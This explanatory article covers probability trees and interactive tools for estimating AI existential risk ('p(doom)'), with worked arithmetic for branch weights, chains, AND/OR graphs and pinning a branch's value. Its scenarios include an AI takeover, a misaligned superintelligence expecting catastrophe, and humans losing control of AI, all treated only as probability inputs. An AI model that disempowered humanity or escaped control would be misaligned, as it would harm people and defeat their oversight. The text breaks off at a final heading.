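# Probability trees for estimating AI risk: how fixing the value of a branch changes the final estimate

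## What does a probability tree calculate?

A probability tree is a diagram that breaks an uncertain event into smaller ones, so that a person can estimate the smaller ones and calculate the probability of the original event from them. The root, at the top, is the event whose probability the person wants. Below it are branches, which are different ways the world could turn out. These split again until they end in leaves, where the person enters estimates. Several public tools now offer probability trees for AI risk, with a root such as an existential catastrophe within the next 30 years. A user can sometimes fix, or "pin", the value of a branch partway up, and the estimates below it then no longer affect the result. How much a pin changes the final estimate depends on how the tree combines its numbers.

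### Degrees of belief

The probabilities in these trees are degrees of belief, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count how often a catastrophe occurs. A probability of 10% is how strongly a particular person expects the event, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A conditional probability, written P(E|A) and read "the probability of E given A", is how likely that person thinks E would be if A were true. P(E|A) and P(A|E) can differ. If it rains, the ground will almost certainly be wet, but if the ground is wet, rain is much less certain, because a sprinkler could have wet it.

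Beliefs are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of the separate ways an event can happen must add up to the probability of the event. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a coherent set of guesses in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reports that he gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, made up of 11% for deaths from an AI takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. If he had put the total at 25%, he would have had to change at least one of the three numbers to make them coherent.

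Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance happen. Someone in the Atacama Desert, where it rarely rains, who gives a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain every morning is coherent but badly calibrated. A tree can keep the final estimate consistent with the probabilities used to calculate it, but it can't make those probabilities accurate.

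### Which doom?

The root of an AI-risk tree is usually called "p(doom)", for "probability of doom". The economics columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream" after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's figure specifies an event and a deadline, but many others don't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that p(doom) has no standard method of calculation, and that "doom" can cover human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a chart of published estimates, groups them by the question each one answers. There are at least four such questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go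 very badly.

Disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer decide their own future, causes the most trouble because people disagree about whether it counts as doom. A comment on the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither worries much about extinction. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and Bob doesn't, so they argue loudly about the number even though they agree on what will probably happen. They do disagree about whether that outcome is acceptable, but their p(doom) figures don't show this. Readers of another post, *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this*, had a similar disagreement about a scenario in which humans keep the solar system and AI gets the rest of the reachable universe. One commenter thought that was a good outcome. Another replied that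 it clearly meets a standard definition of existential risk, so an optimist with a p(doom) of 10–20% might be implying an existential risk above 90%.

One person's p(doom) can vary widely depending on how doom is defined. Christiano guessed a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. Any of these could be called his p(doom). Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers four broad approaches, starting with human extinction.

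A root also needs a time limit. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other versions of the question were worded differently, and one set a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the medians were all 5% except for one at 10%, and points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least 5% for all time. For estimates to be coherent, a later deadline must never lower the probability. The answers varied somewhat more than the medians suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome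 as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

A forecast can also have an unstated condition. The probability that "we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence" is conditional on someone building it, and it can be far higher than the overall probability that AI kills us, because superintelligence may not arrive by the forecast's deadline. As Harford describes it, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts is to tie each one to an objective measure and a deadline, and then wait. Waiting is of little use when the forecast is extinction, but the rest of the advice still applies. It applies before anyone fills in the leaves, because the definition of the root outcome determines what every number in the tree means.

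### Mixture trees: averaging over cases

One way to build a tree is to split the possible worlds into cases that exclude one another and together cover everything, and then average the risk over the cases. This is a mixture tree. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents one in which the top split separates worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely (A) from worlds where it does not (not A). With E for the catastrophe, the law of total probability gives the root:

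P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not A) × P(E|not A)

This formula uses two kinds of number. P(A) is a branch weight, the probability of being in branch A rather than its alternatives, given the branch above. P(E|A) is a branch risk, the probability of the root event if we are in branch A. Suppose a user thinks it 60% likely that we live in a world where AI raises the danger, with a 20% risk of catastrophe in that world and a 5% risk otherwise. The root probability is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, and the AI branch contributes 12 of those 14 percentage points. People easily confuse this 12%, the probability of both being in the AI branch and having the catastrophe, with the 20% risk inside the branch.

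The 20% may itself be the average of a further split. For example, the AI branch might divide evenly into worlds where most of the danger comes from a single AI, with a risk of 30%, and worlds where it comes from several AIs, with a risk of 10%. The tree then has three leaves, at 30%, 10% and 5%. Each leaf's weight is the product of the weights along the path to it, which is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for each AI leaf and 0.4 for the remaining one. The leaf weights always add up to 1.

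The root of a mixture tree is a weighted average of its leaves, so it lies between the lowest and the highest leaf. In the example, no choice of weights could bring the root above 30% or below 5%. Someone whose leaves are all under 10% cannot end up with a p(doom) of 15%, and if 15% feels right to them, they would have to raise at least one leaf to reach it.

The averaging works only if the cases are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can both be true. A follow-up post in the series, *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes the nodes of Herrington's tree as both independent and mutually exclusive. In the technical sense they can't be both. Two events are independent if learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, but learning that we are in one exclusive branch rules out the rest.

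### Chains: multiplying steps

A chain is a sequence of steps that must all happen for the root event to occur. The product rule gives its probability, here for three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If two events always occur together and each has a probability of 50%, the probability of both is 50%, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives 25%.

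*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of safety, all of which must fail before AI destroys humanity. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If they don't, humanity might ban the research. Without a ban, the goals of powerful AI systems might still keep them from destroying us, and if not, humans might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper compares the layers to four biased coins, each tossed only if the previous one came up tails. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of holding gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine at each layer and by a factor of 6,561 in the final risk.

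The product of the probabilities in a chain can never exceed the smallest of them, and each new step lowers it unless that step is certain. Six steps at 90% each give only 53%. A low product is correct if all the steps are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, though some critics complain that long chains make AI risk look too small. A chain can also be worked backwards to check whether someone's estimates are consistent. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who gives at most 80% to AI never becoming extremely powerful, which leaves at least a 20% chance that it does. To keep the total risk under 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that humanity would survive if AI became extremely powerful. Some people who put the total risk under 5% may be reluctant to claim that much confidence.

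### AND/OR graphs

A third form connects claims by logic. A node may need all of its inputs (AND) or any one of them (OR), and the same input can feed several nodes, which is why "graph" is a better word than "tree". If the inputs are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula multiplies the chances that each input fails to happen, which gives the chance that none happens, and subtracts that from 1. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* gives an example in which AI ends human existence if artificial general intelligence arrives AND nobody solves alignment AND nobody can keep rogue AIs under control. General intelligence arrives if scaling continues OR there are new breakthroughs OR a new paradigm overtakes deep learning. If each of the five bottom claims has a probability of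 50%, the probability of general intelligence is 87.5%, and the probability that AI ends human existence is about 22%.

The results of AND and OR depend on how the inputs are related. If two inputs are each at 50% and are independent, AND gives 25% and OR gives 75%. If they always occur together, AND and OR both give 50%. If they never occur together, AND gives 0% and OR gives 100%. Scaling and new breakthroughs are plausibly correlated, since both depend on funding, but the simple formulas assume independence.

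### Fifty per cent everywhere

A user who knows nothing about the question might enter 50% in every field. A mixture tree of any size or shape would then return 50%, because it averages leaves that are all 50%. A chain of six steps would return 1/64, or about 1.6%, which differs from the mixture tree's answer by a factor of 32 even though the user was equally uncertain in both cases.

A chain is a mixture tree in which the builder, not the user, has set the risk at each leaf. The world can drop out of the sequence at any step, and the builder has set the risk to zero in every drop-out branch and to 100% at the end of the sequence. If the user assigns 50% to each of six steps, 63/64 of the probability falls on leaves where the risk is fixed at zero, and the user can't enter 50% for the risk there.

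The tree in Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, shows the same thing in a mixed form. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives in the period in question; p₂ that it takes over the key decisions; p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing; and p₄ that, if its goals start out well, it cannot correct them when they later go wrong. Each is conditional on the earlier steps. Two paths lead to doom, so the tree adds two chains:

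p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four inputs at 0.5, this gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Every end point is either certain doom or no risk from AI, which is why the total isn't 50%. Those zeros are assumptions. The two economists accept that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which could cause disaster without any takeover. If the branch where transformative AI arrives but doesn't take over had a risk of 5% instead of zero, the total would rise from about 19% to 20%.

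A reader also can't tell from the root which beliefs produced it. Growiec and Prettner also get about 20% by assuming that transformative AI is certain to arrive, has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of having bad goals if it does, and a 50% chance of being impossible to correct if its goals start out good. Someone with these beliefs would report nearly the same p(doom) as someone who put 50% on every input, though they would disagree about three of the four inputs.

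### Chance trees and decision trees

Growiec and Prettner call their diagram a "decision tree", as many people do, but nobody decides anything in it. Every junction is a matter of chance. A decision tree in the strict sense adds points where somebody chooses, and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be. A government might choose between pausing AI development and carrying on, with a separate set of chances under each option. The calculation averages over the chances, as a mixture tree does, but at a choice it takes the option with the best expected utility and discards the others. The two economists do have choices in mind, but they keep them outside the tree: they ask how high a p(doom) a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to remove it. (In machine learning, "decision tree" means something else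 again, a model that sorts data by a series of tests.)

In 2012, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, sketched a probability tree of AI's future. The first split was over which transformative event would come first, with illustrative weights of 52% for unfriendly AI, 35% for some other doom, 7% for emulated human brains, 1% for friendly AI and 5% for anything else. The post also described a future version with hundreds or thousands of nodes, and software that would test how much changing a particular input moved the outcome. One reader noticed that in a later tree in the post, the probabilities under each of the two suppositions should have added up to 1 but didn't.

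## What do AI-risk tree tools let a user override?

Several versions of the software imagined in the 2012 post now exist. They differ most in what a user can do when she disagrees with a calculated number. One tool lets her replace it, another lets her only scale it, and in the rest she has to change her inputs.

### The map of the doom debate

The map of the doom debate, which Herrington and eight colleagues released in May 2026, is the tool that lets a user pin the value of a branch. They built it at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety projects, to give people with very different views a shared framework. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction from AI below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%, and people also disagree about which threat is the worst. The team decided that every part of a shared tree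 had to be a mathematical statement, because they thought people would agree on little else.

The tree has four splits, each into two branches. The first separates worlds where AI worsens the danger from worlds where it doesn't. If AI does worsen it, the second split is between danger that comes mostly from a single AI and danger that comes from several. The last two splits apply only to the single AI, and concern whether it has an internal model of the danger it is causing and, if so, whether it expects that danger to occur. This leaves five leaves:

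- AI does not worsen the danger.
- AI worsens it, and the danger comes from several AIs.
- The danger comes mostly from a single AI with no internal model of it, such as a simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power has trusted to retaliate.
- The danger comes mostly from a single AI that has such a model but doesn't expect the catastrophe, perhaps because it has made a mistake.
- The danger comes mostly from a single AI that expects the catastrophe, as in the traditional story of a misaligned superintelligence.

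A complete set of beliefs therefore takes nine numbers: four branch weights and five branch risks. The reset button sets them all to 50%. The leaf for the traditional story then has a weight of only 6.25%, because it lies four splits down, while the leaf where AI doesn't worsen the danger has a weight of 50%.

The first split is harder to answer than it looks, and Herrington and colleagues say they had "a bunch of debates" about how to define it. Its branches are sets of worlds, though they sometimes describe it as a split between catastrophes that AI causes and catastrophes that it doesn't. A world where AI raises the danger can still end in a catastrophe unrelated to AI. In the earlier example, the AI branch had a weight of 60% and contributed 12 percentage points to the root. If the 5% risk in the other worlds is also present in AI-driven worlds, about 3 of those 12 points are catastrophes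 that would have happened without AI. A user who enters only the AI-caused risk in the AI branch will get a total that is too low.

The follow-up post calls the branches both independent and mutually exclusive, which is possible only if one branch of each split has a probability of zero. The post uses both words to mean that the scenarios don't overlap, so the mistake is in the wording and doesn't affect the tree's arithmetic.

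### Labels and node values

Users can change four labels on the map. The danger label sets the root event, which might be an existential catastrophe, everyone dying or the deployment of a bioweapon. The timeframe label sets the deadline. The author label records whose beliefs the tree contains. The perspective label records whether those beliefs are an "inside view", based on the person's own detailed model of how things work, or an "outside view", which also accounts for reasons to doubt that model.

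Editing a label changes only its text. If a user fills in the tree for an existential catastrophe within 30 years and then changes the label to a bioweapon within five years, the old probabilities stay the same until she revises them. Two people who compare trees should check the labels first.

Below the top of the tree, each node has two numbers, and neither is the branch risk. The main one is the probability that we are in that branch and the catastrophe happens. The smaller one underneath is the same probability given that we are already in the branch above. In the earlier example, where half of the AI branch went to a single AI with a risk of 30%, the node for the single AI would have these values:

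- Main number: 0.6 × 0.5 × 30% = 9%
- Number underneath: 0.5 × 30% = 15%
- Branch risk: 30%

All three are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who believes that a single dominant AI would be 30% likely to end in catastrophe may see the 15% and think the map has recorded her estimate incorrectly. She can recover the 30% by dividing the 15% by the branch's 50% weight. The thickness of the lines between nodes represents how likely each kind of world is, not how dangerous it is.

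### The pin

Herrington and colleagues offer the pin as a convenience for people who don't want to fill in the whole tree. A user with no opinion about internal models can pin the single-AI branch by setting its risk directly. Five of the nine inputs then stop affecting the root: the weights of the two splits under that branch and the risks of its three leaves. If she pins the whole AI-driven branch, seven of the nine stop affecting the root, which then depends only on the pinned value, the weight of the AI-driven branch and the risk in other worlds.

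A user can still adjust the sliders below a pinned node, but this doesn't change the estimate at the root, which is confusing if she has forgotten the pin. Clicking a triangle on the node switches between the value she set and the value propagated from below, so she can restore the lower estimates. She can also use the triangle to compare her overall judgement of the branch with the result of her more detailed judgements.

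The map shows which inputs move the root most and where two people's beliefs differ, and it accepts ranges in place of single numbers. It also includes preset worldviews of prominent people for comparison. An AI generated these from the people's public statements, and Herrington and colleagues warn that the people haven't endorsed them. The presets need more caution than that warning suggests, because a public figure may have given a p(doom) but probably hasn't given the probability that a single dominant AI would have an internal model of the catastrophe. Many different sets of nine numbers produce the same root, so an AI that knows only the root has to invent most of them. If the map then shows internal models as the main disagreement between a user and a famous sceptic, the user may be disagreeing with the AI's guess rather than with the sceptic.

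### Are these the right splits?

Herrington and colleagues say that making the tree was valuable in itself. While trying to divide up the worlds, they noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the catastrophe. They hadn't thought much about a powerful and otherwise aligned AI making a mistake, and they now consider it significantly more likely than they did. To someone who doubts that a very intelligent system could blunder so badly, they suggest the point of view of a chimpanzee, who might reason that humans are clever enough to reach the moon and so would never be foolish enough to change their own planet's climate.

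This benefit came from building a tree, and a visitor who fills in a finished one may not get it. Several readers of the post thought the finished tree contained the wrong questions. One called the question of whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe "basically irrelevant", and suspected that the team had added it in response to LeCun's arguments. The reply was that the question came from realising how much the term "AI" covers, including old systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. A missile-detection system that doesn't know what it is doing seemed to the team a different sort of danger from a system that does.

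The same reader wanted questions about whether AI progress would be slow or fast once it took off, whether current alignment techniques would keep working, and whether governments would take extinction seriously. The reply pointed to the timeframe label, which doesn't really answer the first question, because a 30-year deadline is compatible with both a slow takeoff and a fast one, and someone might think the fast one much more dangerous. When another reader complained about mixing misaligned superintelligence with specialised systems, the response acknowledged that in a structure meant for everyone, some parts will be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others."

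A commenter also noted that raising the probability that the AI knows an existential catastrophe is possible raises the final p(doom) on the map. The arithmetic doesn't require this, because moving weight to a branch in a mixture tree raises the root only if the user has given that branch a higher risk than its alternative. Someone who thinks an AI that understands catastrophe well would take care to avoid one can enter a lower risk for that branch, and the root will fall.

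The objection about relevance is harder to meet. One commenter's p(doom) depends mainly on whether governments agree to a strong treaty banning dangerous AI, and on how difficult alignment is. Neither has a node, but she could still use the map by calculating the value of a branch separately. Suppose she gives such a treaty a 30% chance, and thinks the risk in AI-driven worlds is 5% with it and 40% without it. The average is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%, and she can pin the AI-driven branch at that value. Letting people replace a part of the tree they find useless with one of their own seems a better reason for having a pin than saving time. The drawback is that the map doesn't show the treaty, so if she compares her tree with someone else's, they will see that they disagree about AI-driven worlds but not why.

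### Scaling a value instead of replacing it

Petillo's *Probability Calculator*, the tool behind the AND/OR example in *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this*, takes a stricter approach to that problem. Users draw their own graph, set the leaves with sliders, and connect them with AND and OR. They can also invert an input, which turns 30% into 70%, but they can't add or subtract a fixed amount at a calculated node.

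Petillo deliberately left out the option to adjust a calculated node directly because, in Petillo's view, every node should represent a belief that has some basis. Adjusting a calculated node shows that a user dislikes what her other beliefs imply, but not much about why. Petillo thinks a user who dislikes a result should go back to the rest of the model and either work out what needs to change or reconsider the conclusion she wanted.

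But nobody can list every factor, and a graph with missing factors can give its author a number that she doesn't believe. For this the calculator has two sliders on each calculated node. "Skepticism" stands for requirements that the user hasn't thought of, and works like one more input joined by AND. "Leniency" stands for other ways that the event could happen, and works like one more input joined by OR. (The tool's own page calls them conjunctive and disjunctive bias.) If the inputs give a node the probability p, the adjustments are:

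Skepticism s: p becomes p × s

Leniency l: p becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − l)

By default s is 1 and l is 0, and neither has any effect. In the earlier example, three possible routes at 50% each gave artificial general intelligence a probability of 87.5%, and the probability that AI ends human existence was about 22%. Suppose the user suspects that all three routes need something she hasn't listed, such as enough electricity, and sets s to 0.8 to give this requirement an 80% chance of being met. The probability of general intelligence falls to 70%, and the probability that AI ends human existence falls to 17.5%. If she instead suspects that there is a fourth route and sets l to 0.2 to give it a 20% chance, the probability of general intelligence rises only to 90%, because in most cases one of the other three routes would have succeeded anyway.

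A user can adjust skepticism (s) and leniency (l) to reach the answer she wants. To lower a node from p to a target q, she sets s to q/p. To raise it, she sets l to (q − p)/(1 − p). For example, if the calculator has 20%, setting s to 0.5 lowers it to 10%, and setting l to 0.125 raises it to 30%. Petillo acknowledges that, with free choice of leaves and biases, "it's just guessing all the way down". The aim is to let people spell out their reasoning, and a tool that blocked some conclusions would reflect its designer's beliefs instead of theirs. Each node has a description field where the user can defend her choices.

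A slider differs from a pin when the user later changes her mind about something lower in the tree. If new evidence about the inputs to the node she lowered from 20% to 10% doubles its calculated value to 40%, the adjusted value also doubles, to 20%, whereas a pin would stay at 10%. Skepticism multiplies every later change in the calculated value by s, and leniency multiplies it by 1 − l, so the lower nodes keep some influence unless she moves a slider to its extreme. A slider is the right choice if she doubts the calculated value because a factor is missing. If she thinks the lower estimates are worthless, a pin would represent her view better than a slider that keeps half of their influence.

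Petillo advises users of the calculator to set each leaf without regard to its effect further up the tree, since anything else would be motivated reasoning, but also to treat an unwelcome result as a reason to look for changes in the model. These two pieces of advice are in some tension, because someone who revisits her leaves only when she dislikes the result will tend to drift towards the answer she started with. She could guard against this by reviewing them just as carefully when she likes the result.

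Users of the calculator also can't mark two claims as correlated without giving a causal story that connects them. Petillo accepts this as a consequence of requiring reasons for everything, and reports struggling to build useful maps because it was tempting to fudge numbers and skip the causal story. In a planned game version, players would choose policies, each of which would change a leaf or apply a bias, and would win if p(doom) ended up below a target. These choices would make it much closer to a decision tree in the strict sense.

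### Starting partway through

*Map of AI futures* is a flowchart of questions about how AI might develop, ending in good, ambiguous or existentially bad outcomes. Users set the conditional probability of each question's answers with a slider. Each node shows the total probability of reaching it.

A user can't override these totals, but she can click on a node to assume that the world has already reached it. The flowchart then recalculates all the outcomes from that point, so the later questions still count but the ones that led to the node no longer matter. Pinning a branch does nearly the opposite, because it ignores the estimates below the branch and keeps those above it. A user who pins a branch is also giving her opinion of how dangerous it is, without assuming, as she does when she clicks on a node, that we are already there.

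Without a pin, a user who disagrees with the outcome has no quick way to correct it. One user who filled in the sliders got 8.9% for extinction, 1.1% for a good outcome and 90% for something in between. Their own estimates were about 10% for extinction, 88% for utopia and 2% for something in between. Because the two extinction figures nearly match, a tool that reported only p(doom) would have made the tree seem to capture this user's beliefs very well. The user suspected that the tree was missing some key paths and planned to compare the two models later.

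Another user wanted to add a branch because they would give a very different probability of solving alignment depending on whether the solution came soon or after a pause in AI development. This problem arises in any flowchart where separate paths lead to the same question, because one slider sets the probability for all of them. A single slider is enough if the answer doesn't depend on which path led to the question. Otherwise, the user has to enter an average or change the structure, which anyone willing to edit a text file can do in a copy of the site.

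### Tools that multiply a few steps

An app that Noetel published in 2023 is simpler. It starts with the probabilities from a 2022 report by Joe Carlsmith on the risk from AI systems that seek power, and users can replace them with their own. *AI Probability Trees* presents another interactive version of the same chain. Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that it becomes possible to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and arrived at about 5%. (He no longer fully endorses these numbers.)

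In a simple chain, the user can pin only the total, because they entered every other number themselves. In a sense, though, each step's number pins a part of the tree that nobody has drawn. *AI Probability Trees* makes a similar observation about Carlsmith's third step, on whether aligned systems will be much harder to build than systems that only seem aligned. The answer depends on several factors that have no sliders of their own, such as how valuable the systems are and what political pressures their developers face, and Carlsmith's 40% stands in for all of them.

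Carlsmith also said he would probably raise his 5% total by "a percentage point or two" to allow for scenarios that didn't fit his six steps, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". In Petillo's terms, this is a leniency of about 1–2%. It looks more principled in that form because it estimates the chance that catastrophe happens by a route outside the chain. A critic of Noetel's app described one such route, in which a powerful AI could disempower humanity without first doing any of the damage that an earlier step requires.

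Caldwell (2026), in *are we locked into p(doom)*, objects to most of these trees on other grounds. Caldwell worked on the same AI Safety Camp project as Herrington, where an early group tree had about a dozen nodes on an AI model's capacities and only two on the world around it. While trying to improve that tree, Caldwell sorted the claims in such trees into three kinds. Some are empirical, such as "nuclear weapons exist". Some are conditional claims about the future, such as AI exceeding human level within a decade. Others are definitional, such as "Sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals" (goals, like acquiring resources, that an AI adopts as a means to other goals). Caldwell argues that nobody can verify a definitional claim, so nobody can meaningfully give it a probability, and that much of the usual argument for AI doom consists of such claims.

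The claim in this example has no sensible probability until its terms are defined, but it can have one afterwards. If "sufficiently capable" means "capable enough to have instrumental goals", the claim is true by definition and its probability is 100%. If the phrase means "able to do any office job", and the user also says what behaviour would count as having instrumental goals, the claim is an ordinary forecast that could turn out false. Caldwell's advice to settle the definitions before entering any numbers is therefore right.

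Caldwell's own tool replaces the tree with a product:

P(doom) = P(M) × P(C) × P(lock-in)

M is the claim that dangerous conditions can be changed. C is the claim that optimisation, roughly an AI's pursuit of a goal, is strong enough to change them. Lock-in means that conditions are getting worse faster than anyone can correct them. The user chooses one of three sources of risk (misaligned AI, misuse or the combined effect of many systems) and one of three things at risk (human life, the environment that sustains it or infrastructure), then sets the sliders for two points in time. The tool calculates P(doom) at each point and identifies the factor that changed most. Caldwell calls the result a confidence estimate, not a forecast.

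The second factor, C, can't be true unless the first, M, is, because optimisation strong enough to change the dangerous conditions requires those conditions to be changeable. Someone who gives M a probability of 80% and C a probability of 60% should therefore give 60% to both being true, but multiplying the two gives 48%. The formula works if the user reads the second slider as the probability of C given M, which is 75% here, and the lock-in slider as conditional on both. The tool has only three sliders and no way to correct an intermediate result, so misreading one of them directly changes the total.

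The tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Structure | What a user can override | Do lower nodes still count afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrington's map | Mixture tree with four splits | The value of a branch, with a pin | No, until she releases the pin |
| Petillo's calculator | AND/OR graph that the user draws | Nothing directly, but she can scale a calculated node by skepticism or leniency | Yes, usually with less influence |
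| *Map of AI futures* | Flowchart with conditional sliders | The starting point, by clicking on a node | Yes, but earlier questions stop counting |
| Noetel's app | Chain of six steps | The default probability of any step | The steps have no nodes below them |
| Caldwell's tool | Product of three factors | Only the factors themselves | The factors have no nodes below them |

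## How far does the final number move when a branch is pinned?

How far the final number moves depends on how far the pinned value is from the value the tool had calculated, and on how likely the user thinks we are to be in that branch. The example below shows the arithmetic, using invented numbers for the four splits of Herrington's map.

### A worked tree

Suppose a user gives a 60% chance that AI worsens the danger. If it does, she gives a 70% chance that most of the danger comes from a single AI. If most of it does, she gives an 80% chance that this AI has an internal model of the catastrophe, and if it has one, a 25% chance that it expects the catastrophe to happen. She then enters a risk at each of the five leaves, and each leaf adds its weight times its risk to the estimate at the root.

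| Leaf | Weight | Risk | Contribution to the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not worsen the danger | 0.4 | 2% | 0.80 points |
| Danger from several AIs | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 10% | 1.80 points |
| Single AI with no internal model | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 | 5% | 0.42 points |
| Single AI that expects the catastrophe | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.084 | 60% | 5.04 points |
| Single AI with a model that doesn't expect it | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.252 | 8% | 2.02 points |

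The contributions add up to 10.1%. The same total comes from working upwards one split at a time, which also gives the propagated value of every branch:

- Internal-model branch: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 8% = 21%
- Single-AI branch: 0.8 × 21% + 0.2 × 5% = 17.8%
- AI-driven branch: 0.7 × 17.8% + 0.3 × 10% = 15.46%
- Root: 0.6 × 15.46% + 0.4 × 2% = 10.1%

Half of the total comes from the leaf where a single AI expects the catastrophe, although the user gives that leaf a probability of only 8.4%.

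Now suppose she looks at the 17.8% for the single-AI branch and finds it too low. She pins that branch at 30%. The two splits below it drop out of the calculation, and only the top two remain:

- AI-driven branch: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%
- Root: 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 2% = 15.2%

She raised the branch by 12.2 percentage points, and the root rose by 5.1.

### The rule for the shift

At each split, the risk of the branch above is a weighted average of the risks of the two branches below. If one of them rises by 12.2 points and the other stays the same, the average rises by 12.2 points times the weight of the one that rose. The next split up repeats the process with its own weight. The rule for a pin at any height is therefore:

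change in root = change in branch risk × product of the weights on the path to the branch

For the single-AI branch, the root moves by 12.2 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 5.1 points. If she made the same change to the whole AI-driven branch, the root would move by 7.3 points, and for the internal-model branch it would move by 4.1. A change of a given size moves the root more when it is near the top of the tree because it applies to more of the possible worlds.

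The rule also shows the limits of pinning one branch. The leaves outside the single-AI branch contribute 2.6 points regardless of the pin, so the root is 2.6% plus 0.42 times the pinned value. If the user thinks her total should be 25%, she has to pin the branch at about 53%. If she thinks it should be 50%, she would also have to change another estimate in the tree, because even a pin at 100% gives only 44.6%.

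The rule is exact for changes of any size because an unconditional probability, such as the root, is a straight-line function of each input when the others stay fixed. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2022) discuss this property in *You Only Derive Once (YODO)* for Bayesian networks, a broader family of probability diagrams. A conditional probability generally follows a curve. For example, the probability that we were in an AI-driven world, given that a catastrophe happens, is 92% in the worked tree. The pin at 30% raises it to 95%, and a pin at 100% would raise it only to 98%.

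### Stale leaves

Leaves under a pinned branch have no effect on the root. A user who doesn't notice this may misinterpret the result of revising them, or let them go out of date. Suppose she later decides that an AI that expects a catastrophe is more dangerous than she thought, and raises that leaf from 60% to 90%. The root stays at 15.2%. If she has forgotten the pin, she might conclude that this leaf hardly matters, although it contributed half of her original estimate.

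Then she releases the pin, and the root drops to 12.6%, even though she has raised two numbers since she started and lowered none. It drops because releasing the pin removes the 5.1 points it had added, while the leaf's new value adds only 2.5 (30 points times its weight of 0.084). The propagated value of the single-AI branch is now 23.8%, well below the 30% she pinned. Even if she set the leaf to 100%, the branch would reach only 25.8%, so nothing she could learn about that leaf alone would justify the pin.

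Spreadsheets have a similar problem, which *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) calls "hardwiring". A user types a number over a formula in a cell, usually without realising it was there. A survey of one Australian mining company's spreadsheets found such errors in about 30% of them. The number is often right for the person who typed it, but it stays in the file when someone runs the spreadsheet again with different inputs. *An Investigation of the Incidence and Effect of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) makes the same point about numbers that people type inside formulas. The danger grows as the model's builder forgets which values are fixed, or as somebody else takes the model over, especially if nobody wrote those values down.

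Pinning a branch in the map doesn't erase the calculation underneath, as typing over a formula in a spreadsheet would, and one click restores it. But users can also save their trees and share them by link, and someone who opens another person's tree may assume that the total is calculated from the leaves. In the example, they would see a root of 15.2%, although the leaves give 12.6%.

The second spreadsheet paper describes a program that marks accounting students' spreadsheets by testing each formula on data the student hasn't seen. A formula with a fixed number in it can give the right answer on the original data and still be wrong, though students complained when the program rejected formulas that had given the right answer. A user can test a tree in the same way, by changing a leaf and checking whether the root moves. If it doesn't, either a branch above the leaf is pinned or one of the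 weights on the leaf's path is zero. This test catches a pin even when its value matches the one calculated from the leaves. If she had pinned the single-AI branch at exactly 17.8%, the root would still have been 10.1%, and the problem wouldn't have shown until a leaf changed.

### What if she had used leniency?

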